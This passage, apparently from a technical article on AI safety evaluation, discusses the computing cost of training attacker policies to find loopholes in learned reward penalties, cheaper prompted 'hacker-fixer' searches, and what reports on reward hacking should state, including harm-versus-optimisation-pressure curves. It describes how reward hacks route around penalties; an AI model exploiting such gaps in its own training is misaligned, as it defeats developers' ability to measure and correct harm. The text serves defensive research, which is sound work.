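Repeated repairs can also make the reference measure less reliable. If developers compare many versions of a penalty and keep the one with the best reference score, they will tend to choose a version that benefits from the reference's errors. They can guard against this by saving some hidden tests or human review for the final round.

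### Cost

Every search is a training run, so 60 searches may take 60 times as much computing as training the policy the developer wants. In the sensor study, testing six defences on one simulated robot took about 8,292 processor-hours, not counting the work of tuning the defences. In KataGo's nine-round defence, training the attackers took about 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

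The hacker-fixer experiments were much cheaper, at about $5,000 in model fees plus about 48 hours on eight GPUs for the main KernelBench runs. It therefore makes sense for developers to start with prompted attackers and fix the problems they find before paying to train attackers.

Randomly sampling settings also saves money. In the sensor study, a random sample of up to 56 settings produced attacks nearly as strong as the strongest from the full grid, but never stronger. Developers can also give a small attacker more information than the real policy will have, such as the penalty's code or its exact scores. On KernelBench, repairs based on a weak hacker with access to the source code worked against the saved attacks of two stronger models without it. On Terminal Bench they worked only partly, so extra information doesn't reliably make up for weaker ability.

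### What to report

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what a defensible report on reward hacking should state, including what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the evaluators decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. For a learned penalty, a report should also give the settings tried, the amount of computing used for the attackers, the planted gaps that the attackers found and missed, and the false-alarm rate before and after each repair.

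The main result should be a curve of true harm against optimisation pressure. In the three-route example, a developer who tested an ordinary policy only at β = 0.5 could truthfully report 0.7% harm, and readers wouldn't see how near the failure is. Ordinary policies and attackers should have separate curves, with each run drawn individually so that averaging doesn't hide a bad one.

Each training method should also have its own curve, because KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. The developer should mark the pressure the planned training will apply. If the attackers' curve has risen by that point and the ordinary policies' curve hasn't, the penalty's success depends on harm continuing to earn less reward than it did for the attackers. If both curves are flat, the developer shouldn't extend them past the highest pressure tested, since a harder search might find a route around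 the penalty just beyond it.
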